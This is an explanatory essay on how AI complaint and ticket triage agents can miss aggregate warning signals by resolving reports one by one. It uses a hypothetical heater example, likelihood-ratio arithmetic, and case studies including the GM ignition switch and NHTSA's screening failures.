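# How AI triage agents can hide aggregate warning signals by resolving reports one at a time

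## Reports, triage agents and signals visible only in the aggregate

Organisations increasingly use AI systems to deal with complaints, adverse event reports and fault tickets as they come in. Such a system can handle every report sensibly and still leave a fault undiscovered, because some faults show only when someone reads many reports together.

A hypothetical retailer receives 100,000 complaints a quarter. One heater model accounts for 1,000 of them, and 20 of those mention a hot plug. The other 99,000 complaints are about everything else the retailer sells, and 500 of those mention a hot plug.

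One of the 20 customers writes that the plug felt hot after an evening's use. The retailer's AI system apologises, tells the customer to stop using the heater and sends a refund. Another customer had the heater on an extension lead, and the system explains that heaters should go straight into a wall socket. Both answers are good. A worn socket or a cheap extension lead can make a plug run hot, so a single complaint isn't enough to tell whether the heater is to blame. A supervisor could read all 20 conversations, one at a time, and find nothing to correct.

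The shares are harder to dismiss. Hot plugs come up in 2% of complaints about the heater and about 0.5% of complaints about other products. At that lower rate, the heater would have drawn about five such complaints, not 20. The difference does not prove a defect, because a heater draws far more current than a lamp or a radio and its plug is more likely to run warm. Other heaters would make a fairer comparison. The difference is still a good reason to test a few units, but if nobody counts the complaints, the heater will stay on sale untested.

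A *report* is one person's or machine's account of a suspected problem, such as a complaint, an adverse event report or an alert. The retailer's AI system is a *triage agent*, which reads incoming reports and decides, wholly or partly by itself, whether to answer, close, route or escalate each one. Its *case-level accuracy*, the share of individual reports it handles correctly, may well be perfect on these 20. But it has missed an *aggregate signal*, which is evidence of a shared cause that appears only when someone considers several reports together. Finding one takes *pooling*, which means gathering reports to count, compare or read them as a group. The *baseline* is the number of reports to expect if nothing new is wrong, which here is five hot-plug complaints. The gap between 2% and 0.5% is a *disproportionality*, meaning that the problem makes up a larger share of this product's reports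 than of other products' reports.

Real recalls can involve numbers of this order. In June 2026 the American company Vornado Air recalled about 255,000 small tower heaters because the fan blade can come off its shaft, and the heater may then overheat and catch fire. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice, *Vornado Air Recalls SRTH Small Room Tower Heaters Due to Fire Hazard* (2026), the company had received 32 reports of overheating, including eight of fire, or roughly one report for every 8,000 heaters. Shops had sold the model since August 2013. The notice does not date the reports, so an outsider cannot work out the *time to detection*, the delay between the start of a fault and the first alarm that leads to investigation.

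### Two questions for every report

For every report, an organisation has to work out what to do for the person involved and what it can learn about the product, service or population behind the report.

The retailer can usually decide within minutes what to do for the customer, using one conversation, an order record and a refund policy. To judge the heater itself, it needs the other 19 complaints, some idea of how many to expect, and time for them to arrive. At 20 a quarter, a hot-plug complaint about the heater arrives every four or five days, among about 5,000 complaints about other things.

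The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, treats each question as a separate duty. Its *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules* require firms to handle complaints reasonably and promptly, and to identify and remedy "any recurring or systemic problems". A firm might look for root causes shared by individual complaints, then check whether they also affect products that nobody has complained about. Two points in the guidance are especially relevant to AI agents. The data a firm collects on causes may include complaints it settles within three business days, and an agent is likely to settle many complaints that quickly. A firm that finds a systemic problem should also consider redress for customers who were harmed but never complained.

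Firms that collect complaints do not always study their causes. The FCA reviewed practices at 40 firms, and its *Complaints and root cause analysis* (2024) describes complaint reports that seemed to be used mainly for staffing decisions, with little or no analysis of why customers were complaining. In a July 2026 update, the regulator added that smaller firms may resolve some problems informally before they become complaints. Recurring problems can then be missing entirely from the complaint data.

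Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026), manufacturers and importers must investigate customer complaints that allege a product is dangerous, and must keep a register of them. A retailer that puts its own name on a heater takes on the manufacturer's duties. One that sells another company's heater is a distributor, and must act when it "considers or has reason to believe", from information in its possession, that the product is dangerous. It must then tell the manufacturer or importer at once, and make sure that corrective measures follow and that the authorities know.

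It is unclear how this wording applies to the hot plugs. A customer who asks whether a hot plug is normal has arguably not alleged any danger. The retailer certainly has all 20 complaints, but it is a legal question whether they amount to "reason to believe" if nobody has pooled them.

IT departments often go further and manage incidents and problems through separate processes. *Get started with incident and problem management*, a training page from the software vendor Salesforce, describes the goal of incident management as restoring service as quickly as possible, and a problem as the underlying cause of one or more incidents. BMC, another vendor, quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 20000:2018, which defines a problem as "a cause of one or more actual or potential incidents". By these definitions, the retailer has closed 20 incidents without recording a problem.

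### The path of one report

A hot-plug complaint goes through four steps before it leaves the queue, and it may never reach a fifth. An AI agent can act at any of these steps.

1. Intake. The customer writes by chat or email, or phones, and the retailer logs a report. An agent may hold the whole conversation. It may also decide whether the message counts as a complaint at all.
2. Coding, which means assigning the report to standard categories such as product, fault and outcome. An agent can fill in these fields from the customer's own words. "Plug too hot to touch" might go in as overheating, as an electrical fault, or simply as a return.
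3. Decision. The agent answers, offers a refund, asks for details or routes the report to another team. It may do so alone or put a proposal to a member of staff.
4. Closure, which means marking the report as needing no further action, whether or not anyone found the cause. An agent may close the complaint as soon as the customer accepts a refund.
5. Escalation, which means passing a report or group of reports to someone with the authority to investigate the cause. An agent that reads one report at a time can escalate that report, but it has no group to pass on.

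If the agent miscodes one hot-plug complaint in ten, whatever the product, the counts all shrink by the same proportion and the heater still stands out. *Differential loss* is worse. It occurs when reports of one problem with one product go missing or get the wrong code more often than comparable reports. An agent with a ready-made safety tip for heater plugs could cause it by filing only heater-plug complaints as requests for advice.

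*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), distinguishes a "human-in-the-loop" system, in which a person and the machine decide together, from a "human-on-the-loop" system, in which the machine decides and a person checks the result. In either system, the person overseeing the agent may still see only one report at a time.

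Customer service departments commonly use "escalation" in a narrower sense than it has here. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent that Alibaba introduced on its shopping platform Taobao. The agent takes only chats about standard issues, and a human worker supervises each chat. Monitoring software escalates a chat when the issue is beyond the agent's abilities or the customer is growing frustrated, and the worker can also step in unprompted. In either case, the worker takes over the chat and finishes it.

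Every part of that arrangement deals with a single customer. A customer who politely mentions a hot plug and accepts a refund would probably set off neither of the software's triggers. If the worker did step in, they would finish the conversation without investigating the heater.

### Three fields that already pool reports

The methods for finding aggregate signals are older than AI agents, and most of them come from medicine and public health.

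Drug safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, is the work of detecting, assessing and understanding adverse events, according to the US Food and Drug Administration definition quoted in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). An adverse event is a medical problem that follows the use of a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. A patient who feels sick after starting a new tablet might have felt sick anyway, so a single report, like a single hot plug, is often ambiguous. In 1968, after the thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s and early 1960s, the World Health Organization set up a programme through which countries share case reports. Specialists now look for signals both in individual reports and in pooled counts. Since the late 1990s, according to CIOMS, they have used disproportionality analysis to decide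 which combinations of drug and event to examine first. When a count is high, investigators check the signal against other evidence and may refute it. The most useful thing the retailer can borrow from the field is its set of tests for whether a problem comes up too often with one product.

Syndromic surveillance tracks symptoms and medical visits before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. Health departments count, for example, emergency visits for fever and cough or sales of diarrhoea remedies, and compare each day's figure with what they would expect for the season, weekday and place. If a district that normally sees 20 patients with a cough sees 60, an outbreak may be starting, even though no single case would be cause for alarm. The categories are deliberately crude because waiting for laboratory results would use up the days the method is meant to save. The field's methods for tracking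 counts over time and across a map matter when a fault begins with one factory batch or in one region.

Incident reporting systems collect accounts, mostly from staff, of things that went wrong or nearly did. England's health service runs a national system to which staff add over 2.5 million patient safety events a year, according to NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service*. These events include near misses, since the definition in NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* covers anything unexpected or unintended that harmed a patient or could have. Staff can also record risks, worrying outcomes and examples of good care. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* explains that recording is largely voluntary, though records now reach the national system in real time, whereas its predecessor relied on manual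 uploads. Voluntary recording makes the totals hard to interpret, because a rise can mean that more harm occurred or that staff recorded events more diligently. The field has long had to deal with that ambiguity, and with getting reports from the people who notice problems to the people who can fix them.

### Where AI agents handle reports now

Customer service has gone furthest in adopting agents. Alibaba tried its agent in August 2024, when the chats it could take were less than a tenth of the total, and extended it to all its workers the next month. In banking, PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes a software agent at BNY that can read a client's email about an unsettled transfer and pull the records. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, note that companies widely use large language model agents for routine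 support, while people still handle most emotionally demanding complaints. That division does little to bring reports of a hot plug to a person, because a calm message asking whether the plug should be so warm looks like a routine query and would go to the agent.

In drug safety, AI mostly sorts and codes reports, while people make the decisions. According to CIOMS, the Swedish Medical Products Agency and pharmaceutical companies routinely use automated triage of individual case reports. Some organisations also use AI to translate free-text descriptions into standard medical terms. Wu and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration consider completeness checks, duplicate detection and the extraction of set fields increasingly suitable for automation, but they would leave experts to judge whether a drug caused the event in a particular case.

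Patient safety events are the area with the least public evidence that agents are in use. *AI in action, supporting safer care across the NHS*, an article by Radar Healthcare, which sells software to hospitals, presents AI as a way to find patterns and early signs of risk in incident data. That use would help with pooling reports. The article is not evidence that hospitals use agents to read and close staff reports, which is a different kind of product.

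IT and telecoms operators handle huge numbers of tickets, and researchers have built agents for most stages of that work. *ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system, developed at Nokia Bell Labs, in which several agents read a fault ticket, its logs and the technical documentation, then draft a report on the cause and the fix. One agent searches about 130,000 past tickets for similar cases, so the system does read tickets together, but it does this to fix the fault in the current ticket. Javaji and colleagues treat ticket aggregation, which consolidates related reports, as a separate line of research.

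## How closing reports one at a time loses a signal

A single hot plug is weak evidence of a wider problem, so an agent that judges complaints one by one can close all 20 of the retailer's hot-plug complaints even if it considers each one carefully. The signal can also be lost before or after the agent weighs a complaint, and each kind of loss leaves a trace that an auditor can look for.

### Weak evidence and the escalation threshold

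Suppose a defect would raise the share of the heater's complaints that mention a hot plug from 0.5% to 1.5%. A complaint is then three times as likely to mention a hot plug if the defect exists as if it doesn't, so a hot-plug complaint has a *likelihood ratio* of 3. Suppose also that the odds of this model having the defect were about 1 in 10,000 before any complaints arrived. One hot-plug complaint multiplies those odds by 3, to about 3 in 10,000, and few organisations would open an investigation on that basis.

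A complaint about the heater that does not mention a hot plug counts slightly the other way. Its likelihood ratio is 98.5% divided by 99.5%, or about 0.99. To combine all 1,000 complaints, the retailer multiplies their likelihood ratios together:

3²⁰ × (0.985 ÷ 0.995)⁹⁸⁰ ≈ 175,000

The 20 hot-plug complaints multiply the odds of a defect by about 3.5 billion, and the other 980 divide them by about 20,000, so the odds are now about 17 to 1 in favor. Even if they had started at one in a million, they would now be about 1 to 6, which is ample reason to test some heaters.

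An agent that judges each complaint separately against a threshold never does this multiplication. If it escalates a complaint only when the odds of a defect reach 1 in 100, each hot-plug complaint falls short by a factor of about 30. The agent closes the complaint and starts the next one at odds of 1 in 10,000 again. A threshold of 3 in 10,000 would catch the heater, but the agent might then have to escalate all 520 hot-plug complaints that the retailer receives in a quarter, 500 of which are about other products.

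The multiplication is valid only if the complaints are independent, meaning that one customer's mention of a hot plug doesn't make another's more likely, whether or not the heater is defective. The complaints may not be independent if a customer complains twice, a news story about heater fires prompts owners to check their plugs, or a landlord puts 15 heaters into flats with the same old wiring. The calculation also relies on the 0.5% baseline, which may be too low for a heater.

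| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| One hot-plug complaint | 3 | 3 in 10,000 |
| All 1,000 complaints, 20 with a hot plug | 175,000 | 17 to 1 |
| The same, but the 20 came from 10 customers who each complained twice | 3 | 3 in 10,000 |
| The same 1,000, but the baseline for heaters is 1% | 23 | 23 in 10,000 |

Repeat complainers affect the result so much because 10 hot plugs is about halfway between the five expected without a defect and the 15 expected with one. The 17 to 1 figure is therefore a reason to look at who complained and how other heaters compare.

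Making a yes-or-no decision on each report need not destroy the signal. Engineers face a similar problem with sensor networks in which each sensor may send a central computer only its own yes-or-no decision. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) explains that if the decisions are independent in the same sense, the computer's best rule is to add them up, giving more weight to the more reliable sensors. Whether the signal survives depends on which question each decision answers and whether the answer reaches the centre. Recording whether each complaint mentions a hot plug preserves everything the heater calculation needs, while recording only whether to escalate it produces 20 noes that look like any others. *The Value of Feedback in Decentralized Detection* (2011) notes that when sensors can send only a limited set of messages, they lose nothing by sorting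 observations by likelihood ratio. By analogy, an agent could mark a complaint as weak evidence of a defect and still close it.

US rules for trials of experimental drugs distinguish strong single reports from weak ones. Under *IND safety reporting*, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), one case can be enough evidence of a causal link if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, such as the severe skin reaction Stevens-Johnson syndrome. One or more cases of tendon rupture can also be enough, because tendons otherwise rarely rupture in the people taking the drug. For events that are common in those patients anyway, perhaps because of their disease, the sponsor needs an aggregate analysis showing that they happen more often in the treated group than in a control group. Hot plugs are like these common events, so a single report of one is weak evidence.

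Most adverse events seem to be more like the hot plug than the skin reaction. Assessors can attribute few events to a drug after seeing only one or a handful of occurrences, according to DIA Global Forum's *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide*. The scoring systems for judging individual cases are also unsuitable for aggregate data, according to *Important Considerations for Signal Detection and Evaluation*.

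An auditor can detect a threshold loss by comparing the closed complaints with the escalated ones. A text search of the closed complaints finds 20 about hot plugs on one heater model, while the escalated complaints include none.

### A plausible explanation for each report

A helpful agent will look for an innocent cause of a hot plug, such as an extension lead, and is right to give less weight to a complaint that mentions one. But it cannot test that explanation on a single complaint. If extension leads are the cause, owners of other heaters should report hot plugs just as often, provided they use leads just as often. Checking this requires pooled counts.

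"User error" is an especially persistent explanation, because people do make mistakes and a bad design can cause them. From 2005 to 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and medicines in measured amounts. Some pumps had a software fault that occasionally registered one press of the zero key as two. Anyone reading a single report of the resulting overdose could reasonably suspect the nurse who entered the dose. Other pumps did not make clear whether staff should enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. The agency analyzed the reports and product recalls and concluded that many of the problems were related to design and engineering. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) acknowledges that the agency had responded largely case by case, and that "this strategy has not been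 adequate".

The explanation that closes a report can also be an accusation. Between 2000 and 2013, the UK's Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches in England and Wales, using data from its Horizon accounting system. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the Post Office used this data to prove losses that supposedly only theft, false accounting or fraud by the accused could explain. Because the Post Office blamed each loss on the accused, nobody needed a software fault to explain it.

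Local explanations show up in the cause field, where an auditor might find "customer misuse" far more often for one product than for similar products, or a suspicious variety of causes for one symptom. If an agent has attributed 20 reports of hot plugs to extension leads, worn sockets, thick carpets and dust, that variety is a reason to pool the reports.

### Fixing the instance and leaving the cause

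People who solve problems all day often don't address the causes, even when they are good at their jobs. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) distinguishes *first-order problem solving*, in which a worker gets past an obstacle and carries on, from *second-order problem solving*, in which the worker also addresses the cause.

The study draws on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, followed by interviews with 12 nurses. The observers encountered 194 failures, of which 28 were errors and 166 were problems such as missing medicines or broken equipment. For 93% of the problems, the nurses got what they needed but didn't tell anyone about the problem or look into its cause. Only 7% of responses counted as second-order, even though the researchers included anything that drew attention to the problem.

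In one case, a night nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, including extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit was now several sets short, and the hospital still didn't know why the linen had run out.

Tucker and Edmondson looked for hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing, except for the first, which supplied about a third of the observation hours. The sample was therefore not representative, but the pattern was much the same at all nine hospitals, and incompetence is an unlikely explanation given how most of them were chosen. An earlier paper by Tucker's team found only one instance in which anyone changed the system to stop a problem recurring, according to PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*.

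The nurses had little time, and workarounds took about 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift. They also took pride in coping. Seven of the nine who discussed it said they felt gratified when they got round an obstacle. 70% of the interviewees believed their manager expected them to cope alone. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that there was "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures".

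A refund for a hot plug is also first-order problem solving. An agent has no shift to finish and takes no pride in coping, so most of the nurses' reasons do not apply to it, but it can also lack a way to report the underlying problem. If its instructions cover only the current customer and it has nobody to tell about the heater, it will behave much as the nurses did. Targets for closing complaints quickly make this more likely.

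Tucker and Edmondson suggest that the ideal employee for an organisation that wants to learn is a "noisy complainer" who fixes the immediate problem and also tells the manager and the department responsible. It would be reasonable to require a triage agent to do both.

First-order fixes often show up in the accounts, because someone pays for them. The retailer's refunds for one heater may rise even if its complaint codes show nothing unusual. Such payments can be hard to interpret. A letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) cites press reports that the carmaker Tesla repeatedly attributed suspension failures to "driver abuse". Tesla's *Addressing Misleading Claims* (2024) disputes the reporting and points out that the company paid for most of the 120,000 repairs in question under warranty. Paying for a repair suggests that the company did not hold that owner responsible, but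 it does not settle whether the failures had a common cause.

### Customers who stop before the report is complete

A customer whose problem continues may complain again, more impatiently and in more detail. A refund removes the reason to complain again, and a customer who throws the heater away will have nothing more to report.

Agents may offer compensation before customers have explained much of what happened. Ng and colleagues tested language models on simulated complaints in which the customer reveals the facts gradually. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B made its first offer of goodwill, such as a discretionary payment, in its first reply in 92% of conversations. By then the customer had typically given about 19% of their account. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two best performers overall, waited longer but still made its first offer within two replies in 79% of conversations. The simulation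 did not test whether the missing details could have revealed a product fault. Still, if an agent refunds the heater after one message, the customer may never mention that it was plugged straight into a new wall socket, a detail that would have made the complaint much stronger evidence of a fault.

Common service measures can make this loss look like success. In their field experiment at Alibaba, Wang and colleagues measured how long chats lasted, how customers rated them, and whether customers came back about the same issue within seven days. Customers came back after 43% of chats, and the AI agent had little effect on that rate. Fewer repeat contacts are good for a company trying to satisfy customers, but if the company is trying to find a faulty heater, a drop may mean either that customers are happy or that it has lost a source of evidence.

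Reporting a problem repeatedly doesn't guarantee an investigation either. In litigation over the Horizon system, a judge found that a branch operator, Mrs Stubbs, had told the Post Office's helpline about unexplained shortfalls many times. In the judgment, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the judge wrote that the documents produced in her case did not support any suggestion of an investigation.

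Some conversations end without a resolution. In the retail scenarios that Ng and colleagues ran, simulated customers gave up on fewer than 3% of conversations with GPT-5, but on 48% of those with the small, older model GPT-4o mini. If a company's software files a report only when the agent reaches a resolution, it files none for customers who give up or whose complaints the agent treats as requests for advice.

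Losing complaints weakens the evidence even when all kinds are lost at the same rate. Suppose half of all complaints vanish this way, whatever the product or fault. The shares stay the same, but the heater now has only 10 hot plugs among 500 complaints. The likelihood ratio falls from 175,000 to about 420, and the odds of a defect reach only about 4 in 100. Losing some kinds of complaint more often than others would also distort the shares.

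To find these losses, an auditor has to look outside the complaint database. Chat logs and call records will contain conversations that mention a hot plug but have no matching report.

### No memory from one report to the next

People who handle complaints sometimes notice a pattern by luck. If 50 employees shared the retailer's complaints at random, each would deal with about 2,000 in a quarter, and there is a 99% chance that at least one would get two or more of the 20 reports of the heater's plug getting hot. That person might remember the first report when the second arrived, or might mention it to a colleague who had seen another. An agent that starts every conversation afresh cannot recognise the second report as a repeat, even though it handles all 20.

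Handling reports one at a time is a design choice. Retrieving similar past cases is a common task in automated fault-ticket work, according to Javaji and colleagues, and a complaints agent could do the same.

However, retrieval alone doesn't produce a count. A search for the five closest matches returns five results whether the retailer has five similar complaints or 50, and it doesn't provide the baseline. The results may also reinforce a bad explanation. If the agent retrieves five earlier complaints about the heater that were closed with advice about extension leads, it may give the same advice again.

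Activity logs will show whether an agent looked at other reports before closing one. If it did, it is also useful to check whether it linked the matching reports or only reused their answers.

### One model making every decision

Suppose 20 people each receive one hot-plug complaint, and each person has an 80% chance of dismissing it. If they judge independently, the chance that they dismiss all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. On average, four of them will pass their complaint on.

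Suppose that one model handles all 20 complaints. Its judgement of each one may depend on the same assumption, such as that heater plugs always run warm. If there is an 80% chance that the model makes this assumption and applies it every time, it has an 80% chance of dismissing all 20. The expected number of dismissals is 16 in either case, so average case-level accuracy does not show the difference.

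Real decisions will usually fall in between. In the beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe correlated yes-or-no decisions, a correlation of 0.2 between any two dismissals raises the chance of all 20 complaints being dismissed from 1% to about 20%. The 1% figure is also too low for people, who may share a script or a training course. The human workers at Alibaba, for example, followed decision trees with set responses for common problems.

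Researchers have studied a related problem called *algorithmic monoculture*, in which several institutions use the same model and so make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces this concern to work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that a rejected applicant is then less protected by trying another lender or employer than it seems. In that research, one person faces many decision-makers with a common weakness, whereas the heater's many owners bring the same problem to one decision-maker. The chance that all the decisions fail together is calculated the same way in both cases.

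A model's judgements can be very stable when it is given the same input repeatedly. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran decision models, which return a choice with probabilities attached, three times on the same questions. Depending on the model, they chose the same answer in all three runs on 92% to 100% of questions. One of them, JEV, was wrong about 12% of the time but was consistent on 98% of questions, so it must have repeated most of its wrong answers.

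In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a decision model changed its verdict at least once in five runs on about 3% of items in one set of grading tasks, all of them close calls. Answers to more subjective questions varied more. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare to 19 model configurations, ten times per condition. The median share of replies that matched a model's most common answer ranged from 63% to 84% across questions.

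These figures probably overstate how uniformly an agent would treat the hot plugs, because 20 customers would each describe them differently. But they suggest that if the agent is confident that a warm heater plug is normal, asking it again will rarely change the result.

A second model offers some protection, but less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no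 interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

A shared error shows up as a lack of disagreement. All 20 complaints have the same closure reason and nearly the same reply, whereas a mixed group of people would have escalated some of them. Correct decisions can look just as uniform, so an auditor would need someone else to judge a sample of the original messages.

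### Whether agents could pool reports better than people do

AI agents do not have to hide signals. An agent can read every complaint, ask every heater owner the same question about the socket, and fill in the same fields at any hour, whereas the nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study had trouble finding the time to report a problem even once. On this view, the signal disappears because an organisation has asked its agent to settle complaints but not to record what they have in common.

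The objection is largely right, and some of the evidence above supports it. Decision models are very consistent when they choose from a fixed list, and coding a complaint is mostly that kind of choice. Early compensation is also avoidable. When Ng and colleagues trained a small model on better examples of complaint handling, it spent about half as much on goodwill, and the share of simulated customers who gave up fell from 21% to 4%.

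An agent is less consistent when it has to decide what belongs in the record. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model twice extracted the legal issues from 50 court judgments. Its two runs scored 78% for agreement, where 100% means complete agreement, while two human experts scored 88%. For the legal references attached to those issues, the model scored 73% and the experts 97%. A free-text summary of each complaint may therefore be less dependable than answers to a few fixed questions, such as whether any part of the product became hot.

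Better recording can fully solve the threshold problem and the lack of memory. The agent can close a complaint and still record the hot plug, and a separate program can keep the count. Better recording can also make local explanations and first-order fixes much less harmful if the agent records the symptom separately from the supposed cause and before offering a refund.

If a customer gives up after one message, or takes the refund and never mentions that the plug later melted, the company has nothing further to record. It can at least keep the unfinished conversation and have the agent ask one or two questions about the fault before offering compensation.

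Shared error is the hardest of these problems to fix with better records, because the model that makes the error may also write the records. If it classifies hot heater plugs as normal, it may leave the symptom out of all 20 reports, and the pooled count will then be zero.

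## Past cases in which human screeners missed the pattern

People missed aggregate warning signals long before anyone gave the work to AI agents. Two cases are unusually well documented because auditors and judges later went through the files: a faulty ignition switch in American cars, and Horizon, the accounting system behind the UK Post Office prosecutions.

### The General Motors ignition switch

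In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. By June 2015, GM had recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, examines how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had handled the warnings.

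The switch led to two kinds of report. Some drivers complained that the car had stalled, often after a knee brushed the keys. Others reported a crash in which the air bags had not deployed. Either kind of report is ambiguous alone, since cars stall for many reasons and air bags are not meant to deploy in every crash. Finding both in the same models was much stronger evidence of a defect.

NHTSA received 9,266 complaints of all kinds about the recalled models between January 2003 and the recall, only some of which concerned the switch.

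By 2014, a single NHTSA employee was the first to read every complaint, about 330 each working day. He spent roughly half his time on other duties and decided within seconds whether a complaint deserved a closer look. He passed about 10% to eight advanced screeners, who specialized in areas such as air bags or engines. NHTSA encouraged them to search all complaints for similar cases, but four of the eight told the auditors that they didn't do so consistently, sometimes because it took too long.

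This two-stage process began in October 2010, so it can't explain what happened to earlier complaints. The reasons for many of those decisions are lost because screeners did not have to record them until 2013. From then until the recall, NHTSA received 926 complaints about the affected models. The first screener forwarded 27 of them, or 3%, well below his usual rate. The auditors do not explain the difference, but he may have given low priority to engine problems, which stalls resemble, and that would make this a case of differential loss.

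Of the 27 complaints that got through, 11 were reports that front air bags had failed to open. The advanced screeners closed all 11, noting either "no actionable trend indicated" or "minimal hazard". In July 2013, a screener found no actionable trend in a complaint about the air bags of a 2005 Saturn Ion. A complaint about the air bags of a 2007 Ion received the same finding a month later. Neither record includes a reason. The screeners recorded the absence of a trend on individual complaints, though a trend can only exist across several.

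### Similar accounts under different codes

The audit describes several reports of the same fault that ended up in different categories, so anyone who had tried to count them would have had trouble finding them.

| Date | What the document described | Who coded it | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A Saturn Ion's engine shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | NHTSA's contractors | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
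| March 2005 | A Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a highway when the driver's knee hit the key holder | GM | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | A GM repair bulletin warned that keys could turn by accident and cut electrical power | GM | Steering |
| May 2007 | A Pontiac Solstice turned off several times when the driver's knee hit the key ring | GM | Electrical |

A count under any one of these codes would have included one document in four. GM also reported a fatal Cobalt crash as involving none of the listed components, although the attached police report named both the ignition switch and the air bags.

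Manufacturers had 24 broad codes to cover vehicles that may contain over 15,000 components. When they asked NHTSA which code to use, its analysts left the choice to them. Members of the public had to pick up to three parts from a list of 18, and the first screener estimated that between half and three-quarters of complaints named the wrong ones. Errors like these spread reports of the same fault across many categories. Some mislabeling may have been deliberate. NHTSA staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" instead of "fire", which would lower the count of fires but not of other faults.

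The free text of the complaints still contained the connection that the codes had lost. A Wisconsin state trooper investigating the fatal Cobalt crash searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about the ignition of 2005 Cobalts turning off while someone was driving. Three mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. The trooper considered these complaints together with the crash and concluded, in a report dated February 2007, that the key had probably turned and that this had stopped the air bags from opening.

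NHTSA had the trooper's report by June 2007. Two employees reviewed it, but neither noted the link between the ignition switch and the air bags' failure. The car's data recorder also showed that the power had been in "accessory" mode. An air bag investigator noticed this but attributed the failure to the long delay between the first and last impacts. NHTSA's crash investigators had raised the ignition switch as a possible cause in April, but the defects office said its staff never reviewed their report.

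Software also kept staff from seeing some reports. NHTSA used a text filter to help staff choose which of the manufacturers' field reports to read, and the filter couldn't open .docx files. GM began using that format in 2012. Before the recall, staff read one of the 13 later field reports on Cobalts that may have concerned the ignition switch. They didn't realize until after the recall that the filter had been skipping files.

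### Pooled counts that reassured the regulator

NHTSA did pool some of the reports. In September 2007, a screener proposed investigating air bags that failed to open in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel turned the proposal down in November and did not record why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed drivers for not wearing seat belts and had noted that the cars had left the road. An air bag investigator had also argued against the proposal because the two models received this kind of complaint at about the same rate as similar cars.

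The panel did ask someone to watch for further cases. The screener who took on the job left in 2008, and nobody took it over. In 2010, new complaints led another screener to reconsider, but the complaint rate was falling and he dropped the matter. But in a 2011 comparison of 22 vehicles, the Cobalt ranked only 15th for consumer complaints about air bags, yet fourth for fatal incidents and second for injuries in the manufacturers' reports.

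All of these comparisons treated the problem as an air bag problem. NHTSA staff told the auditors that they had never discussed the ignition switch before the recall, so they had no reason to count stalls together with air bags that failed to deploy. The retailer would make a similar mistake if it compared heaters only on complaints coded as "fire", because the heater might look normal while its hot-plug complaints were filed under another category.

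Comparing rates was also reasonable, which made the comparison a persuasive argument against investigating. A low count is reassuring only if the category captures the fault, and this category captured only one of the fault's two symptoms.

### What had changed by 2023

NHTSA agreed to all 17 of the auditors' recommendations in 2015. The inspector general's follow-up audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023), found that the defects office had grown from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021. Of the 75,267 complaints the office received in 2019, 32,482 (43%) involved issues that needed further review. The comparable figure in the earlier audit was the 10% that the first screener forwarded, although the two audits may not have measured quite the same thing.

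NHTSA had also reorganized its investigators by manufacturer instead of by vehicle system. The same team should now see both the stalls and the air bags that didn't deploy in a Cobalt, which previously would have gone to separate engine and air bag specialists.

Under new rules, investigators were supposed to give each potential defect a red, yellow or green score for severity and frequency, and another score for its priority among open issues, but they often didn't. In September 2021, 74 of 182 open issues had no priority score, including some that involved fires and fuel leaks. NHTSA did not have to investigate an issue even if it was scored red. The auditors followed the two top-priority issues in each of five divisions, and more than eight months later five of the ten were still under review, including three scored red.

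Each division had its own database of issues. According to one investigator, NHTSA had planned to use these databases for six months but used them for nearly six years. Investigators had to check several systems that could not share information, and the auditors warned that this could cause investigators to overlook related defects.

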